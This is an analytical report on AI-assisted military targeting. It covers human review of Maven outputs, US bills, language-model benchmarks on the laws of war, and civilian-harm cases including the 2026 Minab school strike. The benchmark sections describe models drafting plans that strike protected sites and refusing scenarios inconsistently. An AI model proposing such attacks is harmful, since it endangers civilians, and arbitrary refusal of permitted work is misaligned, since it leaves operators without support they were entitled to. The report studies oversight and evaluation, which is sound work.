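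Most critics accept that a human gives the final approval but doubt that it means much. In *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, Villar distinguishes control, such as the power to stop an attack, from judgment, which requires someone to work out whether this person or object is a lawful target in these circumstances. If software turns scattered data into a finished target profile, the operator may never learn enough about the situation to make that judgment, in which case approval only makes the process look careful.

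Villar accepts decision support software that only presents information and leaves people to decide which objects may be lawful targets. But much of the software both presents information and helps make that decision. Maven's yellow box, for example, shows where an object is and also suggests what it is.

Villar also overstates the case by treating the loss of context as inherent to target profiles. An operator who can open the information behind a profile, as Israeli analysts reportedly could, may recover much of that context if there is time. A stronger argument is that a profile makes it easy to approve a target without looking further, and that many organisations will reward people who approve targets that way.

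Human Rights Watch points out that if the interface hides how unreliable an inference is, the decision-maker applies the law to a picture of the situation that may be wrong and can't be tested. It adds that a force can't excuse poor checks by citing time pressure that its own choice of AI created. The argument about time pressure is persuasive when the target will stay put, but much less so when the enemy is about to attack.

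Crootof, who teaches law at the University of Richmond, argues that a military that runs a bad process is at fault. A US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, and another US strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. Crootof blames both on confirmation bias, not AI, saying operators took ambiguous information as proof of what they already believed. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. The Pentagon later hired about 166 people to work on reducing civilian harm, then eliminated their positions under Hegseth.

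Crootof's example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner, is weaker. The official inquiry found that the crew misread or misreported accurate data, while Crootof attributes the shootdown to their trust in a machine that had labelled the plane a fighter.

Crootof's article describes automation bias as a danger and states that a human in the loop "is not a solution", so it doesn't defend the Pentagon's answer, despite its title. Crootof and Human Rights Watch disagree mostly about the remedy. Crootof wants to rebuild the process, while Human Rights Watch wants to stop using AI as a basis for targeting until safeguards exist. The loss of the offices that reduced civilian harm supports both positions, because it shows what needs rebuilding and makes a pause more attractive in the meantime.

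### What a human check must include

A reviewer can stop a wrong strike only if they have enough time, access to the evidence, some knowledge of how the software fails, and the authority to refuse. The statement that "humans make decisions" guarantees only the authority to refuse, and only on paper.

The time available to review each target depends on the number of reviewers. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). One commander reviewing them all in turn would have had about 86 seconds for each. In practice, forces divide this work, and staff may have prepared many of the targets long before the war, so the figure doesn't show that anyone rushed. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 63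 people. If the team of 20 in Maven's best-known success story did no other work, each member would need just over three eight-hour shifts.

A commander can't open every source for every target, and doesn't need to if someone else has. The check fails when each person assumes that someone earlier looked at the sources. Assaad and Dorsey want transparency, auditability and human control at each stage, from target development to the assessment after the strike. Controls at each stage answer Villar's objection better than a longer pause before the final approval would, because the people who build the target folder are best placed to spot a bad inference. The commander would still depend on how honestly those people record their doubts in the folder.

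A competent reviewer has to know how the system can fail as well as how to operate it. For instance, a vision model may fail in snow, and a score based on phone data can single out a target's brother by mistake. The Political Declaration and the directive both sensibly call for training, although experiments on automation bias give only indirect evidence that it works. Staff also need to practice the job without the software, or they will gradually lose the ability to tell when it is wrong.

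The Pentagon's case is strongest on authority, because a US commander has the power to reject a target and no software can overrule that decision. An analyst lower in the chain of command has less freedom, especially when superiors want more targets, as source B. told +972 Magazine his did. Crootof's institutional argument is most useful here, because a junior officer can object more easily when a legal adviser or civilian-harm specialist is present and also has the job of objecting.

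If the software logged which sources a reviewer opened, how long the review took and how often reviewers said no, an inspector could tell whether these conditions hold in practice or the review is a formality. The inspector would also have to find out which approvals were wrong, since a low rejection rate proves little by itself.

### Proposals at the United Nations and in Congress

States discussed military AI in Geneva in June 2026, at informal exchanges held under UN General Assembly resolution 80/58. Such exchanges don't create binding rules, so Human Rights Watch, which prepared a briefing for them, treated them as a chance to set the agenda for later talks. It called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". It also wants militaries to keep the speed and scale of their systems within what users can mentally handle, which is closer to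 a rule on review time than anything in the six policies above.

The moratorium's scope depends on what counts as the "basis" of a decision. Suppose a yellow box draws an analyst's attention to a truck, and the analyst then confirms from video and a human source that it carries rockets. If AI counts as the basis of a decision to strike the truck, the moratorium would halt most of what Maven does. If it doesn't, a force could claim to comply by adding a quick human confirmation, which is the formality Human Rights Watch objects to. A workable ban would have to specify how much independent evidence is enough.

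In Washington, senators introduced several bills on military AI in the months before the committee vote on the annual defence bill. Just Security compared six of them and found that none explains how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. The closest provisions are these:

| What the reviewer needs | Closest provision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Gillibrand: uncertain or unusual outputs go to a human for extra review | How long the review should take |
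| Evidence | Kelly: design and testing features that strengthen human understanding | What the reviewer must see before a strike |
| Competence | Schiff: operators must assess whether outputs comply with the law | How to train them to resist automation bias |
| Authority to refuse | Schiff: protection for staff who report misuse of AI | Whether this covers someone who simply rejects a target |

Several of the bills, like the directive, concentrate on weapons. Senator Gillibrand's bill is the clearest exception. The text published by her office (2026) lists "intelligence support to lethal targeting" and decision support in time-sensitive operations among its high-consequence uses. Some high-consequence actions would need approval from senior Pentagon officials, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. Schiff's bill would require records of decisions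 and target selection that reviewers could examine after an attack.

Slotkin's bill would require the Pentagon to show that AI systems for using force have error rates no higher than those of trained humans. This standard is unusually concrete, but it compares the machine with a person. For decision support, it is more useful to compare people working with the software to people working without it, because a fairly accurate system can still make its users less careful. Schiff's bill comes closer to that comparison by requiring tests of how humans and machines interact, in realistic settings with civilians present.

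The Senate Armed Services Committee put parts of these proposals into its defence bill in June. As Liang describes it, the text would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", ways to intervene in or stop a system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a store of reports on failures and near misses. The records would most help anyone investigating a strike. How far the requirements would apply to decision support is less certain, because some, such as manual control and fail-safe mechanisms, suit a weapon much better than a shared map.

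The House committee's version directed the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but was less specific and left more to the department. The bill the full House passed in July, by 219 votes to 206, would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

On 16 September the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which can't itself pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The five witnesses listed in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie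 Endowment, a university ethics centre and a governance institute. The list included nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, so nobody who runs the system was listed to answer the objections.

The defence bill was still unfinished in early December. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on their chamber's version in July, mainly over the Iran war and the size of the budget. On 3 December the Republican leader, John Thune, began the process for a Senate vote on a package that may include the defence bill and government funding, which runs out on 11 December. Richman reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026) that negotiators had not yet released a text, so the Senate committee's AI provisions could survive, shrink to something like the House version, or disappear. If the bill is delayed into 2027, a Congress controlled by Democrats will take it up.

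Even a strong law might not change how operators make targeting decisions. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration has disputed Congress's power to impose some requirements of the previous defence act and has refused to follow others. If it treated a new law the same way, Congress would have to rely on its control of money, on investigations or, at the extreme, on impeachment. A duty to keep records of target selection would help those investigations only if the Pentagon kept the records and handed them over.

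## What tests and casualty records show

Advocates of AI in targeting say that it speeds up the work and spares civilians. The public evidence that it is faster is fairly good. The evidence on civilian harm is much thinner, and some of it suggests that AI increases that harm.

### Speed and accuracy in military use

In the best-known result, a 20-person team from the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in Iraq in 2003. The figure dates from 2024 and describes an older version of the system. Kahn and colleagues write that the corps also cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. But the staff reduction was also about a hundredfold, so this may be the same saving, mistakenly described as a saving in time. If staff and time had each fallen a hundredfold, the labour per target would have fallen by a factor of 10,000, which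 is hard to believe.

The result has also been exaggerated in retelling. Kahn and colleagues call the small team's performance comparable to that of the 2003 cell, but Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then ran the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the team had exceeded it, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Neither comparison covers accuracy, and sensors, networks and digital maps improved over the two decades between the teams, so Maven can't explain the whole difference. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer at Central Command, made a more modest claim in 2024: "The benefit that you get from algorithms is speed."

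Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, according to Lawfare's review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. Yet during a live US raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Suppose a model makes 100 detections and 60 are wrong. If one of the other 40 is a fighter whom everyone else missed, the model was useful on that raid, but an analyst who trusted every detection would still have been wrong 60 times.

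Manson also reports that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, and that its accuracy can drop below 30% in desert where the weather changes the landscape abruptly. These accounts don't define "accuracy", so the figures could refer to the share of detections that are correct or to the share of real objects that the model finds. The figures from the first models are also weak evidence of how well today's models perform.

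A useful test would take footage for which the correct answers are known and give it to analysts working alone, to the model alone and to analysts using the model. It would count false detections and missed targets separately, and time each group. The last group is needed to show whether analysts spend the time they save on checking or on more targets.

### How WARBENCH scores a language model

Language models now summarise intelligence and propose courses of action, so it matters whether their proposals are lawful, even when a human decides. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945. The researchers removed the names of countries and places, cut large wars down to single engagements, and discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised. In each remaining scenario, the model plays a tactical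 commander and drafts a plan. The legal difficulties include human shields, cultural sites and military objectives next to protected buildings.

Three experts in military law turned the legal rules into checklists. Three language models then applied the checklists to every plan, and a majority vote determined whether the plan respected each constraint. The compliance score is the share of constraints respected. A separate score counts how many of the applicable constraints appear in the tested model's output.

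| Model | Constraints mentioned | Constraints respected | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
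| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

A model can score 92% even if fewer than 92 in 100 of its plans are lawful, because a plan can face several constraints. If each plan faced three, and the model had an independent 92% chance of respecting each, about 22% of its plans would break at least one rule.

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, indiscriminate targeting of civilians 19% and restricted weapons 11%. The large commercial models generally made subtler mistakes, such as occasionally misjudging proportionality when balancing several objectives. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals with no sign that they had identified them as protected. An officer would probably notice that a target was a hospital, but a slightly excessive strike in an otherwise competent plan is harder to spot, so the large models' mistakes may be more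 likely to get through review.

Li and colleagues conclude that models produce unlawful plans mainly because they fail to identify that a rule applies, since the models whose output mentions more constraints also satisfy more. That is plausible, but a correlation across nine models could equally reflect general ability. Every model also satisfied more constraints than its output mentioned, so some plans may have been lawful by chance.

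The ranking is less reliable than its decimal places suggest. The three judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, which were also being ranked. Li and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 27 cases, and the published percentages imply that 13 of these were lawful and 14 were not. If so, Claude missed two of the 14 violations, GPT-5.4 missed one and DeepSeek missed three, while the three together raised two false alarms. They therefore erred towards leniency, although a majority vote corrects a missed violation unless two judges miss it. A buyer could reasonably rely on the 37-point gap between the weakest large model and the best small one, but not on the 3.5-point gap between Claude and GPT-5.4.

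Refusals also complicate the comparison. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet region, where the violence was just as bad. The compliance scores apparently cover only the scenarios a model answered, so GPT-5.4's score leaves out nearly a fifth of the test. A staff that relied on such a model could also have requests refused partway through an operation, for reasons that have little to do with the law.

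### Missing reports, smaller models and written reasoning

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the information or replaced them with conflicting reports. They measured the effect on decision quality, a score from 0 to 1 for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting one's own troops. Claude scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.74 with 40% of it missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. Conflicting reports lowered the score more, to 0.48 when 40% of the reports conflicted.

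The models rarely became more cautious or asked for clarification. They tended to pick one report and ignore the one that contradicted it, or to rely on whatever simple number remained, such as a troop count. This is a serious fault in targeting, because the ignored report may be the one about a family moving in. But the quality score gives no points for sparing civilians, so these results don't show how far legal compliance would have fallen.

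Compression did affect compliance. Engineers can compress a model to run on a laptop in the field by storing its internal numbers with fewer bits. Cutting them from 16 bits to four lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 31.0% to 7.5%, and the compressed model still took about 17 seconds per decision, against the test's limit of five. A force that plans to field a compressed model therefore can't rely on tests of the full one.

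Five of the models could write out their reasoning before answering, and doing so raised compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 points while barely changing decision quality. Li and colleagues therefore suggest a simple safeguard, telling the model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything, but they did not test that instruction on its own. They also say that violations fell even where the written reasoning left the final choice essentially unchanged, so some of the gain may have come from plans that read better to a judge with a checklist. Testing this would require comparing the attacks themselves, with the legal discussion removed.

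### Choosing targets from a menu

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured what AI models choose to strike as a crisis develops. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models. In each simulation, six fictional nations, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 turns. Every turn, each nation chose three actions from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The list included strikes on five military targets, five dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp, so a lawful military target was always available.

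| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

These totals cover 252 actions by six nations over a whole crisis. LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes are about 1.4% of those actions, and Gemini's 0.90 are less than 0.4%. Both rates are far too high for an act the law forbids outright, but they are much lower than that of a model that proposes bombing a hospital most of the time.

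The strikes also came in clusters. Dividing the average number of civilian strikes by the share of simulations that had any gives roughly five per affected simulation for each of the three models. The models differed mostly in how often a simulation had any civilian strikes, and much less in how many it had once they began. Retaliation among six copies of the same model could explain the clustering. If so, testing a single recommendation in isolation would miss much of the danger.

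To measure tolerance for harm, Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a casualty value, averaged from three historical attacks. A bridge counts as 5, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. LLaMA's average in those last five turns was 37.4, higher than the value of any dual-use target, so some of its strikes must have been on civilian targets. The casualty values are rough, since they ignore the time of day, warnings and how many people are present, and Drinkall uses them only to compare models. A strike on a dual-use target may also be lawful, so the last column of the table counts legally doubtful choices rather than violations.

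Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have made the models more likely to choose them. The study also had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether officers given the same menu for 14 turns would have done better or worse. Running that comparison would be fairly inexpensive.

### From a simulated choice to a deployed system

In both studies the model plays the commander, whereas in Maven it assists one. Staff may also give it the rules of engagement, a no-strike list and instructions that the public versions never received, which could prevent many of the violations. But the results could also be worse in real use, because the intelligence is messier and the model may only write a summary. A checklist of rule violations would not catch an important fact missing from that summary.

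The models have also changed. Neither study included Grok, which Maven now uses, and Drinkall's three models were already old by the time Maven dropped Claude. Newer models may score higher than those tested in early 2026, but no one should assume without testing that a more capable model will make more lawful choices. The choice of model does matter, since some models proposed unlawful attacks several times as often as others under identical conditions. A force could run such a comparison before every change of supplier.

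Such a test is much more informative when it includes human reviewers. Suppose 8% of one model's proposals are unlawful and reviewers catch three-quarters of those, so that 2% of all its proposals are unlawful and pass review. If 20% of a second model's proposals are unlawful, but so crude that reviewers catch 95% of them, the figure is only 1%. Compliance scores alone would rank the first model higher, even though reviewers would approve fewer unlawful proposals from the second.

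### Somalia before and after Maven

Records of real strikes include everything that a simulation leaves out, but they make it much harder to isolate the software's effect. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of US strikes in Somalia, written by the investigative journalist Namir Shabibi. Maven reached Baledogle Airbase there in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting, which Shabibi (2026) cites in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version. The analysis compares the two years up to that month with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

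| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 or more |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

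That higher toll could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap that large would occur fairly often even if the underlying risk had not changed.

The rules changed as well. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which lifted Obama-era restrictions and loosened the near-certainty standard for strikes there. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could raise civilian deaths even without an algorithm.

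The March date also makes the comparison less clear, because the "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules. A month-by-month count would show more clearly when harm per strike rose. A rise in the spring of 2017 would make the rules the more likely cause, while a rise only in 2018 would give more reason to suspect Maven.

The toll per strike may hide part of Maven's effect. Maven was meant partly to find more targets, faster, and if it did, it caused some of the additional strikes. Dividing the toll by the number of strikes hides that increase. The toll per strike is a fair measure if looser rules produced the extra strikes instead. Nobody outside the military can say how much of the increase came from Maven and how much from looser rules.

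Maven's arrival at a base doesn't show that anyone used it. Lawfare's review describes special operators who found the software useless and disconnected it. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. This suggests a willingness to experiment there but doesn't connect the software to any particular death.

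Even the death counts are disputed. In February 2020 US Africa Command still accepted only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars put the number as much as 6,800% higher, or almost 140. *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019) reports the command's argument that al-Shabaab, the armed group it was fighting, passed off old footage as new and coerced people into making false claims. Some claims may well be false, but the command's figure could be right only if hundreds of strikes and raids killed almost nobody by mistake, at a time when mistakes were common in other US air wars.

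The Somalia record therefore doesn't show that Maven killed more civilians, but it counts against the confident claim that Maven protected them. A large protective effect should have visibly lowered the civilian toll per strike, unless the looser rules cancelled it out. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but its reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, includes no figures.

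### Barisha, 2019

A strike in Syria shows more directly how a detection can lead to civilian deaths. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi (2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven's software detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

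On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, as its developers built it to do, and a test of accuracy would have scored the detection as a success. Somebody then had to judge whether the people inside were a threat to the raid, and no improvement in vehicle detection would have answered that question.

The case also shows how AI can add to civilian harm without making an error. The three men might have driven home if the software had not detected the vehicle. Commanders would want such software because the same detection might have saved American soldiers if the vehicle had carried fighters. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. What the commander saw on the screen and how long the decision took remain unknown.

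### Iraq, 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that killed three people at a US base in Jordan. Airwars reported that the XVIII Airborne Corps, home of the 20-person team, was responsible for the strikes. Later that month Moore told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away.

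The Pentagon has accepted that it killed Al-Rawi. A civilian-harm report in late 2024 found it "more likely than not" that the strike had caused two civilian deaths, and another in July 2025 confirmed the death of one man, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a repost of an article in The Independent. Al-Rawi's brother said the family received a letter of condolence but no compensation from the US military.

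When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had been at fault, Central Command's spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

The two answers are compatible only if investigators don't record which software contributed to a target, in which case they would find no indication of AI whether or not staff used it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and found that they don't examine the technology behind the choice of target. AI also may not have mattered here. If the car was the intended target and al-Rawi was a bystander, the failure was in estimating collateral damage or watching the street, not in identifying the target.

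Still, the spokesperson's second answer is the most important evidence in the case. The military had investigated this single strike and admitted that it caused a death, yet its command could not say whether AI had played a part. Unless better records exist elsewhere in the Pentagon, the department cannot know whether AI has reduced civilian harm across thousands of strikes.

### Data that would decide the claim

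Forces could supply most of the missing information by keeping better records. For each strike, they would need to log whether AI detected the target, nominated it or only helped to choose the weapon, along with the software's version and output. The log would also need the rules in force, the type of target, the collateral damage estimate and the harm that investigators later found. It should include the candidate targets that staff rejected, because records of completed strikes alone would not show whether a system helped people to call off bad ones.

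To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of harmful strikes from 14% to 20%, at the usual level of statistical confidence, researchers would need about 600 comparable strikes with AI and 600 without. The Somalia data include 64 with AI and 153 without. Samples of the size needed are not out of reach, since US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

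Finding strikes made without Maven for comparison is harder, because every US combatant command now uses it and none is left as a control group. The best remaining comparison is probably in older records. Commands and units received Maven at different times, so researchers with access to those records could check whether harm changed when each one got the software or when the rules changed for all of them. They could also give analysts recorded cases with known outcomes and randomly choose which analysts get the AI's help, which would put nobody at risk.

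Outcomes are also hard to assess, although official investigations can find a great deal when they take place. In 2026 a Pentagon report required by Congress accepted that two strikes on Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The public record on Somalia has thinned since Africa Command stopped publishing casualty assessments in the spring of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). Africa Command carried out 124 strikes there in 2025, almost twice the previous record of 63, after Hegseth had again loosened the rules. If researchers repeated the Somalia comparison for these years, looser rules, more strikes and unrecorded AI use would again confound it, and they would have no official casualty figures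 to check.

Researchers should report total civilian deaths as well as civilian deaths per strike. If AI halved the deaths per strike but allowed a force to carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by 50 percent. Whether that counts as reducing harm depends on what the additional strikes achieved, and on whether the force would otherwise have fought longer or used deadlier methods.

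## The 2026 strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. There is no final count. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers dead, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children.

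US staff were using the Maven Smart System to prepare and rank targets for the campaign. People at several stages reviewed the site before commanders approved the attack, but none of them caught the error.

### What outside evidence establishes

In 2013 the school building was still part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval compound. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published by Just Security, adds that the watchtowers were gone, the school's walls were blue and pink, and it had three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The school had a website with dozens of photographs of pupils and appeared in Iranian business listings.

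The evidence that the missiles were American is also strong. Weapons specialists identified them as Tomahawks, which neither Iran nor Israel is known to have. Within days, US military investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but by June he was saying that "mistakes are made", according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. As of September, his administration had not directly accepted responsibility.

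A UN fact-finding mission on Iran found in September that the school building was "the intended point of impact". This ruled out the possibility, left open by early reports, that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, with direct hits on the centre of the school. The first missile struck the lower floor. Shortly afterwards, a second struck the upper floor, where children had moved.

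Just Security reports three strikes on the compound and says the second hit a prayer room where the principal had gathered the pupils. The two accounts differ on details but agree that the second missile killed survivors of the first. An officer watching the site between those strikes could have had a last chance to stop the attack, but it is not public whether anyone was watching or whether the crews had launched all the missiles before the first one landed.

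### How an old label reached the strike list

What happened inside the US military is less certain, because the accounts come almost entirely from unnamed officials. The accounts agree that the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the naval base. Central Command officers used that listing to create the coordinates for the strike.

The Minab strike was one case of a familiar problem with outdated target data. The Pentagon's main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. A more automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says that some of the target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

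In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who drew up the strike list. CNN's sources similarly described a finding that stayed in a separate tool. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting the database.

Old imagery can explain only part of the error. The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old, so they would date from about 2019. By then the fence had been up for at least three years, and playground markings had been visible since 2017, according to Newser. Even the old images should therefore have shown a school. Either nobody examined them closely for signs of one, or somebody did and mistook the school for part of a base.

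CNN reported in July that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had also warned that records on Iranian sites were years out of date and needed rechecking. Senior commanders reportedly set the alerts aside, for "expediency" according to two of the three sources. According to Aydogan's (2026) summary of the report, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, analysts had updated records on mobile and high-threat sites first and left fixed sites largely unverified. This order made sense for locating targets, since launchers move and buildings don't, but it could miss a building that had become a school.

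Officials cited by Bloomberg seem to contradict this. The New Indian Express, retelling the Bloomberg investigation, reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders all handled the target, and that confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout. Both accounts could be true if reviewers carried forward an old judgment of high confidence while a separate alert marked the record as old. The stated confidence would then have reflected how sure somebody had been years earlier. A display that lowered the stated confidence as a record aged would have made the conflict obvious.

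The UN mission reported that the US relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. This is consistent with the explanation that the listing was outdated, because a tip about a commander is more believable if the building is thought to be part of a base. But it could also mean that somebody made a fresh decision about the site shortly before the attack. If so, officers had a recent reason to look at the building as well as an old record to check.

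### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before, so staff had to assess and approve the targets within days. The pace then slowed. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

Software made the opening pace easier to reach by cutting hours of targeting work to minutes. Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets a day, up from 1,000, though US forces struck far fewer than 5,000 a day in Iran. The number of people available to check the targets did not rise comparably.

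A simple sum with invented staffing shows what tempo does to a review. Suppose 50 people review targets for 12 hours a day, which gives 36,000 staff minutes, and four of them must look at each target in turn:

| Targets to review per day | Staff minutes per target | Minutes for each of the four reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (1,000 over five days) | 180 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 9 |
| 5,000 | 7.2 | 1.8 |

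If comparing a record with a recent image and searching the web for the address takes 20 minutes, the check fits easily into the time available in the first row. In the second row, it would leave the other three reviewers about five minutes each, and in the third there isn't enough time for it. The real staffing is unknown, but these estimates suggest that a few days could have been enough for the check if commanders had insisted on it.

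Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk the most, from ten people to one under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and no member of the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, citing ProPublica, reports that the Pentagon once had about 200 people on this work and eliminated around 90% of it. Central Command later refilled a few posts.

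Assuming the same hypothetical 12-hour day, ten people with five days to review 1,000 targets would have 36 minutes for each, and one person would have less than four. One person could still help by reviewing only the riskiest records. If 100 of the targets were buildings in towns and had an alert about old data, that person would have 36 minutes for each. Even the full team might have missed the school, but its members would have started by asking who lived, worked or studied there rather than whether the building belonged to the navy.

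Experienced targeting staff were scarce too. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

In the blog post *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, dolos speculates that the building had been in a contingency plan for war with Iran since before it was a school. If that is right, the military had about ten years to correct the entry, and the rush of the last few days matters less because it only removed the final opportunity.

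### What part Maven played

No public evidence shows that AI chose the school. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and that human error was more probable. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the cause was an intelligence error in the target list.

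Reports also differ on what Anthropic's Claude, then part of Maven, did in the campaign. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times writes that Claude helps identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. Neither reports that Claude suggested the school.

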